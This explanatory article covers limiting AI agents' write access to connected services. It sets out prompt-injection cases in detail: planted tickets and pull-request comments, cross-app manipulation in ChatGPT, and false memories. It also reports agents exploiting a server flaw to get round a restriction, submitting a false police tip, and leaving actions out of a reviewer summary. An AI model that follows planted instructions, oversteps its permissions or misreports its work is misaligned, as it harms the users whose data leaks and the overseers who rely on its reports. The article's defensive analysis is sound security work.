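# Restricting write access for AI agents connected to external services

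## How an agent reads from and writes to a connected service

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools. A tool is one named operation, such as searching a mailbox or posting a reply. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the user states a task in ordinary language and the model calls one tool after another until it has finished. A connector, called an "app" in ChatGPT's menus, is the integration that lets the agent use an outside service. Through connectors, agents now work in people's mail, documents, support tickets, code and databases.

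Some tools only fetch data, while others change, delete, share or send it. Restricting an agent's write access means withholding the tools that do more than fetch, or allowing them only under certain conditions, to reduce the damage the agent can do if it makes a mistake or an attacker misleads it. How much this helps depends on what passes between the model and the service during a single request, and on who wrote the text the service returns.

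Many connectors follow an open standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which dates from November 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits and more than 950 MCP servers in the directory for Claude, Anthropic's assistant. The Model Context Protocol (2025) defines the host as the application the user talks to, the client as the connector inside that application, and the server as the program that offers a service's tools.

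A support assistant at a small company might have four connectors. It can read customers' tickets and post replies at the ticket desk, and search, read and send messages in the support mailbox. It can also read and share files in the document store, and fetch web pages. These capabilities are ordinary. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* lists searching, reading and sending for Gmail, and reading and sharing files for Google Drive, though by default Claude asks the user to approve each message it sends and each file it shares.

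### From the user's grant to the service's answer

Before the assistant can use the mail service, the employee who sets it up has to sign in to the service and approve the connection. The assistant then gets an access token instead of the employee's password. IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2024), a draft of the standard that MCP's authorization is based on, describes an access token as a credential that represents specific access attributes, such as scope and lifetime. A scope is a named permission. For Gmail, each of Google's scopes is a string that names the application, the kind of data and the level of access, so reading and sending mail can be separate permissions on one mailbox.

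Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes the exchange between client and server. The client first sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and can specify the scope the client needs, such as `files:read`. The client opens a browser window, the user approves, and an authorization server issues a token, which the client attaches to every request. If the agent later tries to change a file with a token that carries only `files:read`, the server should refuse with an "insufficient scope" error that specifies `files:write`. The client can then ask the user to approve a broader token. Because the server checks the token and not the model's reasons, it refuses the request regardless of what text led the model to make it.

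The standard also advises clients to follow the principle of least privilege by requesting only the scopes they need. However, authorization is optional in MCP, and a server that runs on the user's machine normally takes its credentials from that machine's environment.

An agent using a token from an employee's account can reach, at most, what the employee can reach. According to Anthropic, Claude inherits each person's permissions from the connected service, so a support assistant connected by the head of a department could have broad access. A separate setting determines whether the agent may use a given tool without asking. Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* distinguishes the two steps as connecting and permitting. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* makes the same distinction. A user can let ChatGPT read freely and have it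 ask before making changes, but that choice does not widen or revoke the access the provider has granted.

After connecting, the client requests a list of tools from the server. Each entry has a name, usually a plain-language description, and a schema that formally specifies the tool's arguments. Under the Model Context Protocol, the server may return only the tools that the token's granted scopes permit, so the list for a token without permission to send mail can omit `send_mail`. The application places the tool descriptions in the model's context, which is the text the model uses to generate its next words.

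Suppose a customer opens a ticket complaining that the company charged her twice in March. The model reads the ticket in its context and writes a call, which consists of the name `search_mail` and an argument, such as the customer's name and the word "invoice". The model only writes the call. The client turns it into a request, attaches the token and sends it to the server. The server runs the search and returns the matching messages as text, which the client adds to the context. The model continues from this longer context. It might next look up the refund policy in the document store, and then write a call that posts a reply on the ticket.

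The model selected all of those tools itself. The Model Context Protocol describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them on its own, based on the context and the user's prompts. The standard recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but it leaves the implementation to each application's developers.

### Data goes out in a read as well

A read action, such as searching a mailbox, is a tool call meant to fetch data without changing anything in the service. A write action, such as posting a reply, creates, changes, deletes, shares or sends something. Products sort their tools roughly this way. Anthropic groups a connector's tools under headings such as read-only and write/delete, and OpenAI gives sending an email, editing a record and changing sharing settings as examples of actions that may need additional review.

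"Read" and "write" describe what a call does to the service's records, not which way data travels. In both kinds of call, the agent sends arguments to the service, which then returns a result.

When the assistant searches the mailbox for the customer's name, the name goes to the mail provider, which already holds her messages, so the search reveals little to it. A web fetch sends its argument, a web address, to whoever runs the site at that address. If the model has put the customer's order number in the address, the site's owner receives it even if no page comes back. The fetch still counts as a read because it changes nothing in any service the company uses.

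In ordinary use, an agent can send a connected service more than a few search words. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, when ChatGPT uses an app, it may share relevant conversation content with it, along with relevant stored memories if the user has that feature on. The Model Context Protocol recommends that applications show the user a tool's inputs before calling it, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration", which is the movement of private data to a place where an attacker can see it. This recommendation applies to reads as well as writes.

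### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

When an agent calls a connected service, it gets back text that somebody wrote. A ticket about a double charge, for example, could come from a customer or from someone posing as one. Untrusted content is text or images that someone other than the user or operator could have created. Prompt injection occurs when someone places instructions in content the agent reads and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

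In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it. The candidate does this without needing access to the recruiter's system.

He compares this with SQL injection, an old attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent that with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the data to the database separately, so that the data can never run. A language model has no separate input for data. It receives the operator's rules, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the ticket as one sequence of tokens (roughly, fragments of words), and predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Developers can make an attack harder by marking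 where the outside text begins, or by training the model to give that text lower priority than real instructions, but neither method rules out an attack as a parameterised query does. David C thinks it very possible that nothing ever will, and he calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can manipulate into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

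Users also want agents to act on some of the instructions they find, a difficulty that better training would not obviously remove. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that sets out to summarise one issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, learns from the page that the issue depends on another, and decides to summarise both. The support assistant should likewise obey a refund policy that tells staff to ask for an order number first, which it would not do if it ignored every instruction in a tool result. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a welcome adjustment from an injection by where the text came from and how much it changes the task, but agents have poor means of establishing where an instruction came from.

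Attackers have adapted to better models. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible pretexts. One email from 2025 posed as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and succeeded in 50% of tests against ChatGPT. That figure doesn't represent the usual risk, because it comes from a single attack, and the user had made the attack easier by telling the agent to read and check every source on the subject. When attackers try to extract secrets, most of the attempts that OpenAI knows of fail because the model refuses. Still, a filter must detect a lie to catch an email like this one, often without the context to do so, and an attacker whose first email fails can write another.

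### Where outsiders can write and where data can leave

Identifying the system's sources and sinks helps show what an injection could achieve. A source is a place where the agent can read private data. A sink is any action or display through which data can reach an outsider. OpenAI takes both terms from traditional security engineering but uses "source" for the attacker's way of influencing the agent. In the support assistant, OpenAI's source would be the malicious ticket, while the source in the sense used here is the mailbox full of invoices.

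| Connector | Read action | Write action | Private data it holds | Outsiders who can put text into it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket desk | Read tickets | Reply to a ticket | Customers' names, orders, complaints | Anyone who opens a ticket |
| Mail | Search and read messages | Send a message | Correspondence, invoices | Anyone who has the address |
| Document store | Read files | Share a file | Contracts, policies, staff records | Anyone who can share a file into the store or edit one already there |
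| Web fetch | Fetch a page | None | None | Anyone who publishes a page |

Outsiders can write into all four, though not equally easily. The ticket desk is the most exposed, because the assistant's job there is to read what strangers write. The mailbox is nearly as open. An attacker can add a file to the document store if it accepts files from outside the company, but needs an insider or a stolen account if only staff can add and edit files. Privacy International cites a demonstration in which a file shared on Google Drive could manipulate a chatbot with access to that drive, and another in which a malicious calendar invitation could lead to the disclosure of emails.

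An agent's actions differ in where they can send data and how much they can send. `send_mail` can send text to any address the model fills in. Sharing a document can expose a whole file in one call. A reply on a ticket reaches only the person who opened it, but that person may have planted the malicious instructions. Web fetch is the only connector with no write action, but it can still send data out in the address it requests.

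David C suggests assuming that an injection could do as much harm as an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. On that assumption, anyone who can open a ticket could use the company's `send_mail`.

### How common tools that write have become

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) presents what it describes as the largest dataset of agent tools to date, with 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers. Stein found the servers on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and in Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. The tools date from November 2024 to February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, sorted them by what they do. Perception tools access and read data, for example by searching tickets. Reasoning tools analyse data or concepts, and include calculators and planners. Action tools directly modify something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen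 human validators labelled 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

Perception tools still outnumber action tools among published tools, 51% to 36%. But action tools' share of usage rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and from 21% to 71% for servers from registered companies.

Stein had no record of actual tool calls and approximated usage by downloads from two package registries, NPM and PyPI, with data for 3,854 of the servers. Each download of a server counts as one use of every tool on it, so a developer who installs a mail server only to search old messages also adds to the count for its sending tool. The download counts also exclude servers that run remotely and the ready-made connectors that chatbot users switch on. These connectors have been gaining write tools, and Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* covered one such addition in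 August 2026.

Developers also mostly download servers for software and IT work, which differs from the work of a ticket desk. Software and IT tools make up 67% of published tools, and servers for such work account for 90% of server downloads. General-purpose tools, those that operate a web browser or a whole computer, drove most of the rise in action tools. Stein's action category covers more than writing to a connected service, since it also includes interacting with websites and running code. An agent that uses a browser tool only to look things up still counts toward the 65%.

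The rise is decent evidence that developers increasingly give agents tools that can change things, but weak evidence about how often an agent like the support assistant sends mail. Anyone who wants an agent that only reads may care more that 11,174 of the 19,388 servers in the same study, about 58%, include at least one action tool. Someone who installs a server to read from a service will, more often than not, also get tools for acting on it.

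## How text planted in one service can leak data from another

The support assistant's job requires it to read the company's documents and post replies on tickets. Together, these abilities let a stranger whose only account is at the ticket desk obtain an internal document.

Suppose the stranger opens a ticket about a refund and adds a paragraph, worded as a note to support staff, asking whoever handles the ticket to quote the company's internal discount policy. An employee tells the assistant to work through the morning's tickets. When the assistant reads this one, the planted paragraph enters its context along with the employee's request. The assistant searches the document store and opens the policy, which sets out how much staff may offer a customer who threatens to leave. It then posts a reply containing the policy, and the stranger reads it.

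The leak takes three steps: the assistant reads untrusted content, reads a private source, and sends the private data out through a sink, in this case a ticket reply. The first two steps are reads and need permission to read tickets and files. The third is a write and needs permission to reply to tickets. The first two can also happen in the opposite order. If the assistant had already opened the discount policy for an earlier ticket, the policy's text would still be in its context, and the planted paragraph would only have to make the assistant post it.

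*The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes the same leak with two real products. An agent can read a company's internal documentation in Confluence and can read and answer tickets in Zendesk, a help desk. A customer's ticket leads the agent to a sensitive Confluence article, which the agent then posts as a Zendesk reply.

### The lethal trifecta

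The software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can steal data through an agent that can read private data, also takes in untrusted content, and has some way of sending data to outsiders. Because models cannot reliably ignore planted instructions, he thinks the only reliable defence is to remove one of these three capabilities.

The trifecta applies to a whole session, meaning everything that shares one model's context. A session has every capability that any of its connectors supplies, so an attacker can steal data once the connectors together supply all three, even if each supplies only one or two. Adding a connector never removes a capability, and it can complete the trifecta.

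| Connectors in the session | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document store that only staff can edit, reading only | Yes | No | No |
| Web fetch | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both of the above | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mail, searching and reading only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mail, with sending | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Connectors that are safe on their own can be unsafe together, so reviewing them one at a time can miss the risk. An administrator might approve a document store because no outsider can write to it, and web fetch because it holds nothing private. But if an agent has access to both, an attacker can plant text on a web page that instructs the agent to open a contract in the store and leak its terms by including them in the next web address it requests.

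The administrator also has to count what the assistant could do before anyone added a connector. PromptArmor points out that most AI applications have built-in features, such as web search, that supply one or two of the capabilities. Stored memories carry private details from one session into later ones, so starting a new session does not always clear them.

Few connectors are safe even on their own when all their tools are enabled. PromptArmor's audit of nine common connectors, including those for mail, calendars, code and customer records, lists sensitive inputs, untrusted inputs and outputs for every one. The Confluence connector in its example is an exception because it only reads, and presumably because only staff write the articles. The Zendesk connector is more dangerous than the example suggests, because a help desk also holds other customers' complaints and an attacker could ask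 for those without needing Confluence.

Text from outsiders can also arrive through a service that looks internal. Willison describes a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs that used a common setup, in which emails to a Zendesk help desk automatically become tickets in Jira, which software teams use to track their own work. When a developer asked the coding tool Cursor to look into one of these tickets, the agent read a stranger's text. At least some of the time, it then searched the developer's code for a secret access token and sent the token out in a web address.

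Cursor's makers replied that this was a known issue and advised users to choose MCP servers that access only trusted content. Willison considers that difficult because attackers have so many ways to get text to a model. He generally finds it easiest to remove the agent's means of sending data out.

### Three leaks through a write action

GitHub stores code in public or private repositories. Anyone with an account can open an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that uses such an issue and GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers set up an account with several private repositories and a public one for a simple Pacman game, where they planted an issue. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The model read the planted issue, fetched material from the private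 repositories and published it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository. This publicly revealed the names of the owner's private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

The agent used the owner's access throughout. The model was running in Anthropic's desktop application, which asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "always allow" and stop watching.

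Invariant Labs found no bug in the server's code and concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem alone with a server patch. It recommended giving agents access only to the repositories they need, and proposed a rule limiting each session to one repository. Once the agent has read the game's issues, the rule blocks any call that names a different repository. This separates the untrusted content from the private data, but it also blocks legitimate tasks that involve two repositories. Invariant Labs makes the software that enforces the rule, so it had a commercial reason to favor a remedy outside GitHub.

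A server-side check can still catch part of the leak. GitHub (2025) announced in August that its server would inspect tool calls involving public repositories for secrets, such as access tokens, to stop agents from exposing them to outsiders. In the Pacman case, this check would protect a password but would probably miss the salary and the moving plans, which don't look like credentials.

The second case is closer to the support assistant. Jira Service Management is Atlassian's help desk software, which companies use to take requests from outsiders through a web portal. *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) demonstrates a leak that begins when an outsider submits a malicious ticket. A support engineer handles the ticket with Claude Sonnet, connected through Atlassian's MCP server. Using the engineer's permissions, the model reads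 internal data that the outsider should not see and writes it into the ticket, where the outsider can read it. Only the engineer's agent contacts the MCP server. In a similar 2025 demonstration on the database service Supabase, a support ticket led an agent to copy data from private tables into the ticket.

Waizel and colleagues, who work for the security company Cato Networks, searched Google for the addresses that these portals use and found many that someone could potentially attack. They blame a common design pattern rather than a single vendor. They name no fix, but suggest a rule in Cato's own product that blocks or flags calls that create, add or edit. Like that rule, Atlassian's published precautions leave the customer to prevent the leak. Atlassian recommends that customers who connect an agent to its products give the agent minimal access and tools, and require a person's approval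 before any action that changes data.

In July 2026, Manifold Security published a third case, on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing code and software releases. The attacker needs more access than in the first two cases, because the attack requires the right to open a pull request in one project. According to *Invisible Ink* (2026), an account of the attack by the security vendor Secure.com, Manifold's researcher Francisco Rosales put his instructions in a hidden comment in the pull request's description. The web page does not display such comments, but Microsoft's MCP server passes them to the agent word for word.

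When a reviewer asked an agent to check the attacker's pull request, the agent opened a confidential wiki page containing production secrets and pasted its contents into a comment on the pull request. It also started a release in a payments project where the attacker had no rights, and left these actions out of its summary for the reviewer. Manifold got the same result with two agents, Copilot CLI and Claude Code.

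The agent could do this because it acted with the reviewer's permissions, as Underhill (2026) also notes in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*. Reviewers are usually more senior than the people whose code they check and can open more projects, so the review gives the attacker access to an account with broader permissions.

Microsoft already had a partial defence called spotlighting, which wraps outside text in markers so that the model can tell it from instructions. It had applied the markers to wiki pages and release output but not to pull request descriptions. Microsoft had acknowledged Manifold's report but had not released a fix when Manifold published its findings. Marking the descriptions too would make the attack harder, but this kind of marking cannot rule it out.

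All three cases are demonstrations, and none documents a theft from a real company. Neither Invariant Labs nor Cato gives a success rate, so their results show that the leak is possible but reveal little about how often it would work. Security companies that benefit from alarm ran all three. Anyone can still check the basic claim against the permissions. Outsiders could write in, the agent could read private data, and it could publish a pull request or a comment. Without the tools to publish, the agent could not have exposed the data there.

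Willison notes that when researchers found such leaks in finished products, the vendors almost always fixed them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. Users who combine tools from several vendors don't get that protection, because no vendor is responsible for the combination.

### The confused deputy

*Invisible Ink* emphasises that the agent in the Azure DevOps case had permission for every action it took. The same is true of the other two cases. Each service checked whether the token allowed the call, and it always did, but the employee who had granted the access still got a result she never wanted.

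Programmers knew about this kind of failure long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translated source code into a form the machine could run, let users name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, and the operating system let it write to any file in its home directory so that it could save them. That directory also held the company's billing records.

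One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to the file's directory. It could, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy traces the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the user's permissions because the user had started it, and it had its own permission to write in its home directory. When it asked to open a file, it had no way to specify which authority it was using. The user could therefore choose a file, and the compiler's own permission would open it. Similarly, in the ticket example, the stranger names the document and the employee's token opens it. An agent is harder to protect than the compiler because it can pick up a document's name from anywhere in its context, while the compiler took the file name from one known place.

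Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to specify which of its two authorities it was using. Hardy found this clumsy, and some applications soon needed more than two. He preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant access to it. A user who wants output in a certain file gives the compiler a capability for that file. Someone with no right to the billing file has no capability for it, so the attack fails without an extra check.

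By analogy, a ticket should be able to lead the support assistant only to records that the customer may see. This is hard to enforce because if the assistant opens the discount policy, neither the call nor the access token records whether it acted on the employee's request, the ticket or both. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally define what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks. They relate that definition to information-flow integrity, the requirement that untrusted inputs must not influence trusted actions.

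### Leaks through a shared channel

An agent can also leak data when nobody is attacking it. Suppose the head of support connects the assistant with her own account, which has access to staff records, and then adds it to the team's chat channel. A colleague asks in the channel who could cover the late shift on Friday. The assistant searches the document store and replies that one team member can't, because she is having surgery that week. The head of support was allowed to read that record and post in the channel, but her team wasn't allowed to see the record.

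The services could not catch this because each checks only its own permissions. Let R(d) be the people who may read document d, and A(s) the people who can see what the agent posts to sink s. The document store checks that the head of support is in R(d), and the chat service checks that she may post to s. Sharing the document's contents is safe only if A(s) ⊆ R(d), meaning that everyone who can see the post may also read the document. Neither service checks this, and if different companies run them, neither has both lists. A reply that draws on several documents is safe only for people who may read all of them.

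The attacks above also break this condition. In the Pacman case, R(d) was the owner alone and A(s) was everyone on the internet. An attacker chooses a document and a sink for which the condition fails, but a user can also do this by accident when asking an ordinary question.

The audience can also be wider than the user realises. PromptArmor notes in its audit that companies can share channels in the chat service Slack with outside organisations. Stored memory is another route for leaks, because a detail from a private session can come up later in a session with a different audience.

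Blocking untrusted content therefore doesn't prevent this leak, which needs only private data and a shared place to post. Connecting the assistant through an account that can read only what everyone in the channel is allowed to read would prevent it, but the head of support would then lose the assistant's help with her confidential files, at least in that channel.

### What the trifecta leaves out

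Willison devised the trifecta to describe data theft. An attacker who wants to cause damage doesn't need access to private data or a way to send it out. Untrusted content and a harmful write action are enough, as when Rosales's agent started a release in the payments project. Waizel and colleagues also describe a hypothetical attack in which a ticket from a partner's hijacked account makes the agent add a comment to every open issue in Jira. The comment links to a fake internal page that installs malware on the computer of any employee who opens it. Data theft may follow, but the agent's role in the attack ends when it posts the comments.

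An agent with no way to communicate externally could still post those comments, since they stay inside the company until an employee clicks. PromptArmor's version of the trifecta accounts for this by replacing external communication with "downstream actions", which include changes to an internal system. Meta's Agents Rule of Two broadens the condition similarly.

The trifecta also doesn't account for how likely an attack is to succeed. An agent either has all three capabilities or it doesn't, whether a planted instruction works half the time or once in ten thousand attempts. Willison defends this all-or-nothing test by arguing that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because an attacker will look for the 1% that work. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance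 in 300.

Real attempts are not independent. A model that refuses one message will probably refuse a close copy of it, while an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it on many companies. A hundred strange tickets at one small company would also probably attract attention, but an attacker could instead plant one issue on each of a hundred public repositories and wait for the owners' agents to read them.

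Since so many useful agents have all three capabilities, a company that applies the test to its own agents may find that most fail. To decide which to restrict first, it needs to know how easily outsiders can write to each agent, how much the agent's token can read, and who sees what the agent posts. An assistant that answers public tickets using the payroll manager's account should be restricted well before one that can open only the product manuals.

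## Damage done by write access itself

An agent with write access can delete a customer's records, email the wrong person, make a private file public or spend the company's money. In security terms, such actions harm the integrity of data when they make it wrong, and its availability when they stop people from using it. An attacker can cause this damage by misleading the agent, but the agent can also cause it by mistake.

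### What people can undo, and what they notice

The support assistant can already post replies, send mail and share files. Suppose the company also lets it edit and delete files and issue refunds.

| Write action | Can the company undo it? | Who would notice first? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a file | Usually, if the store keeps deleted files or the company has a backup | The next employee who needs the file |
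| Change part of a file | Yes, if the store keeps old versions and someone knows which one is right | Possibly nobody |
| Send a message or post a reply | No, it can only send a correction | The recipient |
| Share a file with outsiders | It can withdraw access, but outsiders may already have a copy | Possibly nobody, since the file looks the same to staff |
| Issue a refund | Only if the recipient or the bank returns the money | Whoever checks the accounts |

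A small edit to a file can do more damage than deleting the file. If an agent changes the limit in a refund policy from $50 to $500, staff may follow the wrong figure for months. Restoring the old version takes a minute, but it doesn't recover the money already refunded.

Some payments are final as soon as the agent makes them. Stein points to cryptocurrency transfer tools and cites cases in which criminals manipulated agents into transferring hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth. Most action tools in Stein's data support medium-stakes work such as editing files, but potentially high-stakes financial tools are growing fast.

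Attacks and mistakes can do the same damage. Withholding the write tool protects against both, while keeping outsiders' text away from the agent protects only against attacks.

### How one ChatGPT app changed a request to another

Changing one value in an ordinary request may be enough for an attack, and the user is less likely to notice this than a strange action by the agent. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) tested this in ChatGPT, where all the apps in a chat share one context.

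The researchers wrote a malicious app for finding tourist attractions and a harmless hotel app, and ran both only in their own accounts. The hotel app has a single tool, `find_hotels`, which takes a location as its first argument. When the user asks the malicious app for viewpoints near Tokyo, it returns a genuine list but also posts a message into the chat's context saying that the user is really going to Osaka. It does this with a function that OpenAI offers to every app. When the user later asks for hotels, the model calls `find_hotels` with Osaka as the location, and the hotel app, though working correctly, returns hotels in the wrong city.

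In a second version of the attack, the message tells the model to call the hotel tool immediately, although the user hasn't asked for hotels. The malicious app has no permission to call that tool itself, but the model does, which makes the model a confused deputy like Tymshare's compiler.

Both versions of the attack worked on all six models tested, which ranged from o3 to GPT-5.5 and were available in ChatGPT in May 2026. GPT-5.2 Thinking treated the app's message as if the user had written it, so the researchers reworded the message as a correction from the user. They ran several fresh chats for each model and version, but their results table doesn't include how often the attack worked.

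The function that carried the message has ordinary uses, such as asking the model to summarise an app's results. Of the 888 apps in ChatGPT's directory in May 2026, 75 used it. Wang and colleagues also found two undocumented settings for the function. One gives an app's message the same priority as OpenAI's own instructions, and the other hides the message from the user. The attack works without either setting, and the researchers found no published app using them. They reported the problem to OpenAI in March 2026. OpenAI said it was outside the scope of its bug bounty, and both settings were still accessible in May.

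Removing the function would not solve the problem, because apps have other ways to influence the model. Text in a tool's description, which the app's developer writes, also affected GPT-5.5's later behaviour. But the model resisted every instruction the researchers placed in the structured data a tool returned, perhaps because of its safety training. Wang and colleagues would prefer to give each app a separate context and have the model pass along only what another app needs. They concede that the model would still have to read an app's results before passing them on, so a malicious app could mislead it.

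The experiment is weaker evidence about write actions than it might seem, because the hotel app can only search. Nothing changes in any service until the user books a room in the wrong city. Wang and colleagues expect the second version to do more harm with tools that confirm bookings or send messages, but they did not test any. Models probably would not fill in a booking tool's arguments much more carefully than a search tool's, though an application might ask the user to approve the booking first.

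A real attacker would also have to get the malicious app through OpenAI's review and persuade people to connect it. Wang and colleagues doubt the review would catch the app, because an app can fetch the text of its messages from its developer's server after OpenAI approves it.

The same method could make a service unavailable. If the malicious app's message included an instruction never to use the hotel app, the user would lose access to it for the rest of the chat, and the hotel company would see no sign of an attack on its servers. Wang and colleagues describe this possibility but leave testing to future work.

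### Mistakes without an attacker

Agents also misuse write tools when nobody is trying to mislead them. Stein cites incidents in which agents mistakenly deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and attributes the damage to tools that let the agents send emails, run code and modify databases. An agent without such tools can still give a wrong answer, but a person has to act on it before any record changes.

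Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended. In one test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and included a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police.

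According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude wrote in the tip form that it might have information about the case and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The page contained no description of the killer. Claude left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions covers only what its author thought of, and whoever wrote this one probably didn't anticipate that the model might submit a tip to a murder inquiry. Anthropic believes that the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, but an investigator who read the tip would still have had a false witness statement.

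The police did not catch the mistake, although the recipient of a message is usually best placed to notice one. The model submitted the tip on July 18, and it was marked as spam in the police website's records. Anthropic did not discover it until September 28, ten weeks later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. They called the delay "unacceptable".

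In a more technical case that Anthropic reports, Claude Mythos Preview needed a tool on a university's server for a scientific analysis but could not reach it. Bot Mutiny describes how the model found a flaw in a script on the server and used it to run commands there. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The term fits the university case well but the false tip less well, because no restriction blocked the model in that case.

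Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, but it has cut its internal tests off from the live internet until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

Estimates of how often agents take destructive actions depend heavily on how researchers measure it. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety documentation for Mythos Preview, reports that the model behaved destructively 18–25% of the time in coding tests where the evaluators supplied the beginning of its output, compared with 40–48% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. It also reports that in Anthropic's automated monitoring, fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's outputs circumvented a restriction.

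The first figure comes from conditions the evaluators arranged, so it overstates the everyday risk. The second covers only circumvention, so it excludes errors such as deleting the wrong file. Even at a rate just below 1 in 10,000, a company whose agents produce 100,000 outputs a week could see nearly ten cases a week. Mistakes may also be correlated. As Stein notes, many agents run on the same underlying model, so a fault in that model can recur in all of them.

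### How an outsider's text becomes a trusted record

An agent that can both read and write can copy an outsider's text into a place where only insiders normally write. The same agent in a later session, or a different agent, then has little reason to doubt the text.

Suppose a stranger opens a support ticket and mentions in passing that returning customers no longer need an order number to get a refund. This is false. On Friday, an employee asks the assistant to email the team a summary of the week's refund tickets. The assistant includes the claim but doesn't say who made it.

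On Monday, another employee starts a new session and asks the assistant to answer a customer who wants a refund but has no order number. The assistant searches the mailbox for the rule, finds Friday's summary and tells the customer that she doesn't need an order number. The following Friday's summary reports her refund as an example of the rule. The mailbox now contains two internal messages that support the stranger's claim.

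The first session needed permission to read tickets and send mail, and the second needed permission to read mail and reply to tickets. Together they moved the claim from a ticket, which anyone can write, to a message from the support team's address. Christodorescu and colleagues would judge an instruction partly by where it came from, but by Monday the claim would appear to come from a coworker. A filter that looks for commands might not help either, because the stranger never gave a command.

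The summary could also mislead the employees directly, since they read it too. Any other agent with access to the mailbox could pick up the false rule, even if it has no connection to the ticket desk.

### False memories

Many agents have a long-term memory that can fail the same way as this mailbox. The agent, or a separate program that watches its conversations, saves facts and preferences from one session. The application then adds the relevant ones to the model's context in later sessions.

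*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) tested whether an attacker could use a document to plant a false memory about the user. The attacker could not see or edit the memory and took no part in the later sessions. Each of the 700 test cases paired a document, such as a news article, a legal filing or a piece of code, with a false memory. In 500 cases the false memory was meant to change what the assistant said or believed, and in the other 200 it was meant to change how the assistant used its tools.

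GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases, and Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more resistant, storing only 15 of the 200 memories about tool use. The researchers used one language model to propose wordings for the planted text and another to criticise the ones that failed, so these rates reflect a determined attacker.

Storing a false memory does no harm by itself. The application must also retrieve it in a later session, and the model must then act on it. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is therefore

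P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(acted on, if retrieved).

If each stage had a 90% chance of succeeding, the whole attack would succeed about 73% of the time. When Pulipaka and colleagues combined the stages, using a separate program to manage the memories, the attack produced the behaviour the attacker wanted in 41.0–73.9% of the conversation tests. In tasks that used tools and were closely related to the false memory, it succeeded up to 66% of the time. Some defences reduced the number of false memories stored, but their effectiveness varied across models and against attackers who adapted to them.

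*Hidden in Memory* shows that a false memory can survive into a later session. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to a false memory over many sessions. The researchers gave agents 155 sequences of tasks drawn from office work, travel, banking and Slack. The attacker added text to the result of a single tool call, and the agent then carried on with ordinary tasks. All five memory systems they tested were susceptible, though the effects varied considerably. Adapting the planted text to a particular memory system raised the attack's success by roughly 2% to 31%.

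Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which planted text can resurface. In persistence, the original entry stays in memory and the system retrieves it again. In propagation, a later session writes the planted text into a new entry or a previously harmless one. Propagation can happen when the agent acts on a false memory and the system then saves a record of what it did, much as the second Friday summary recorded the mistaken refund.

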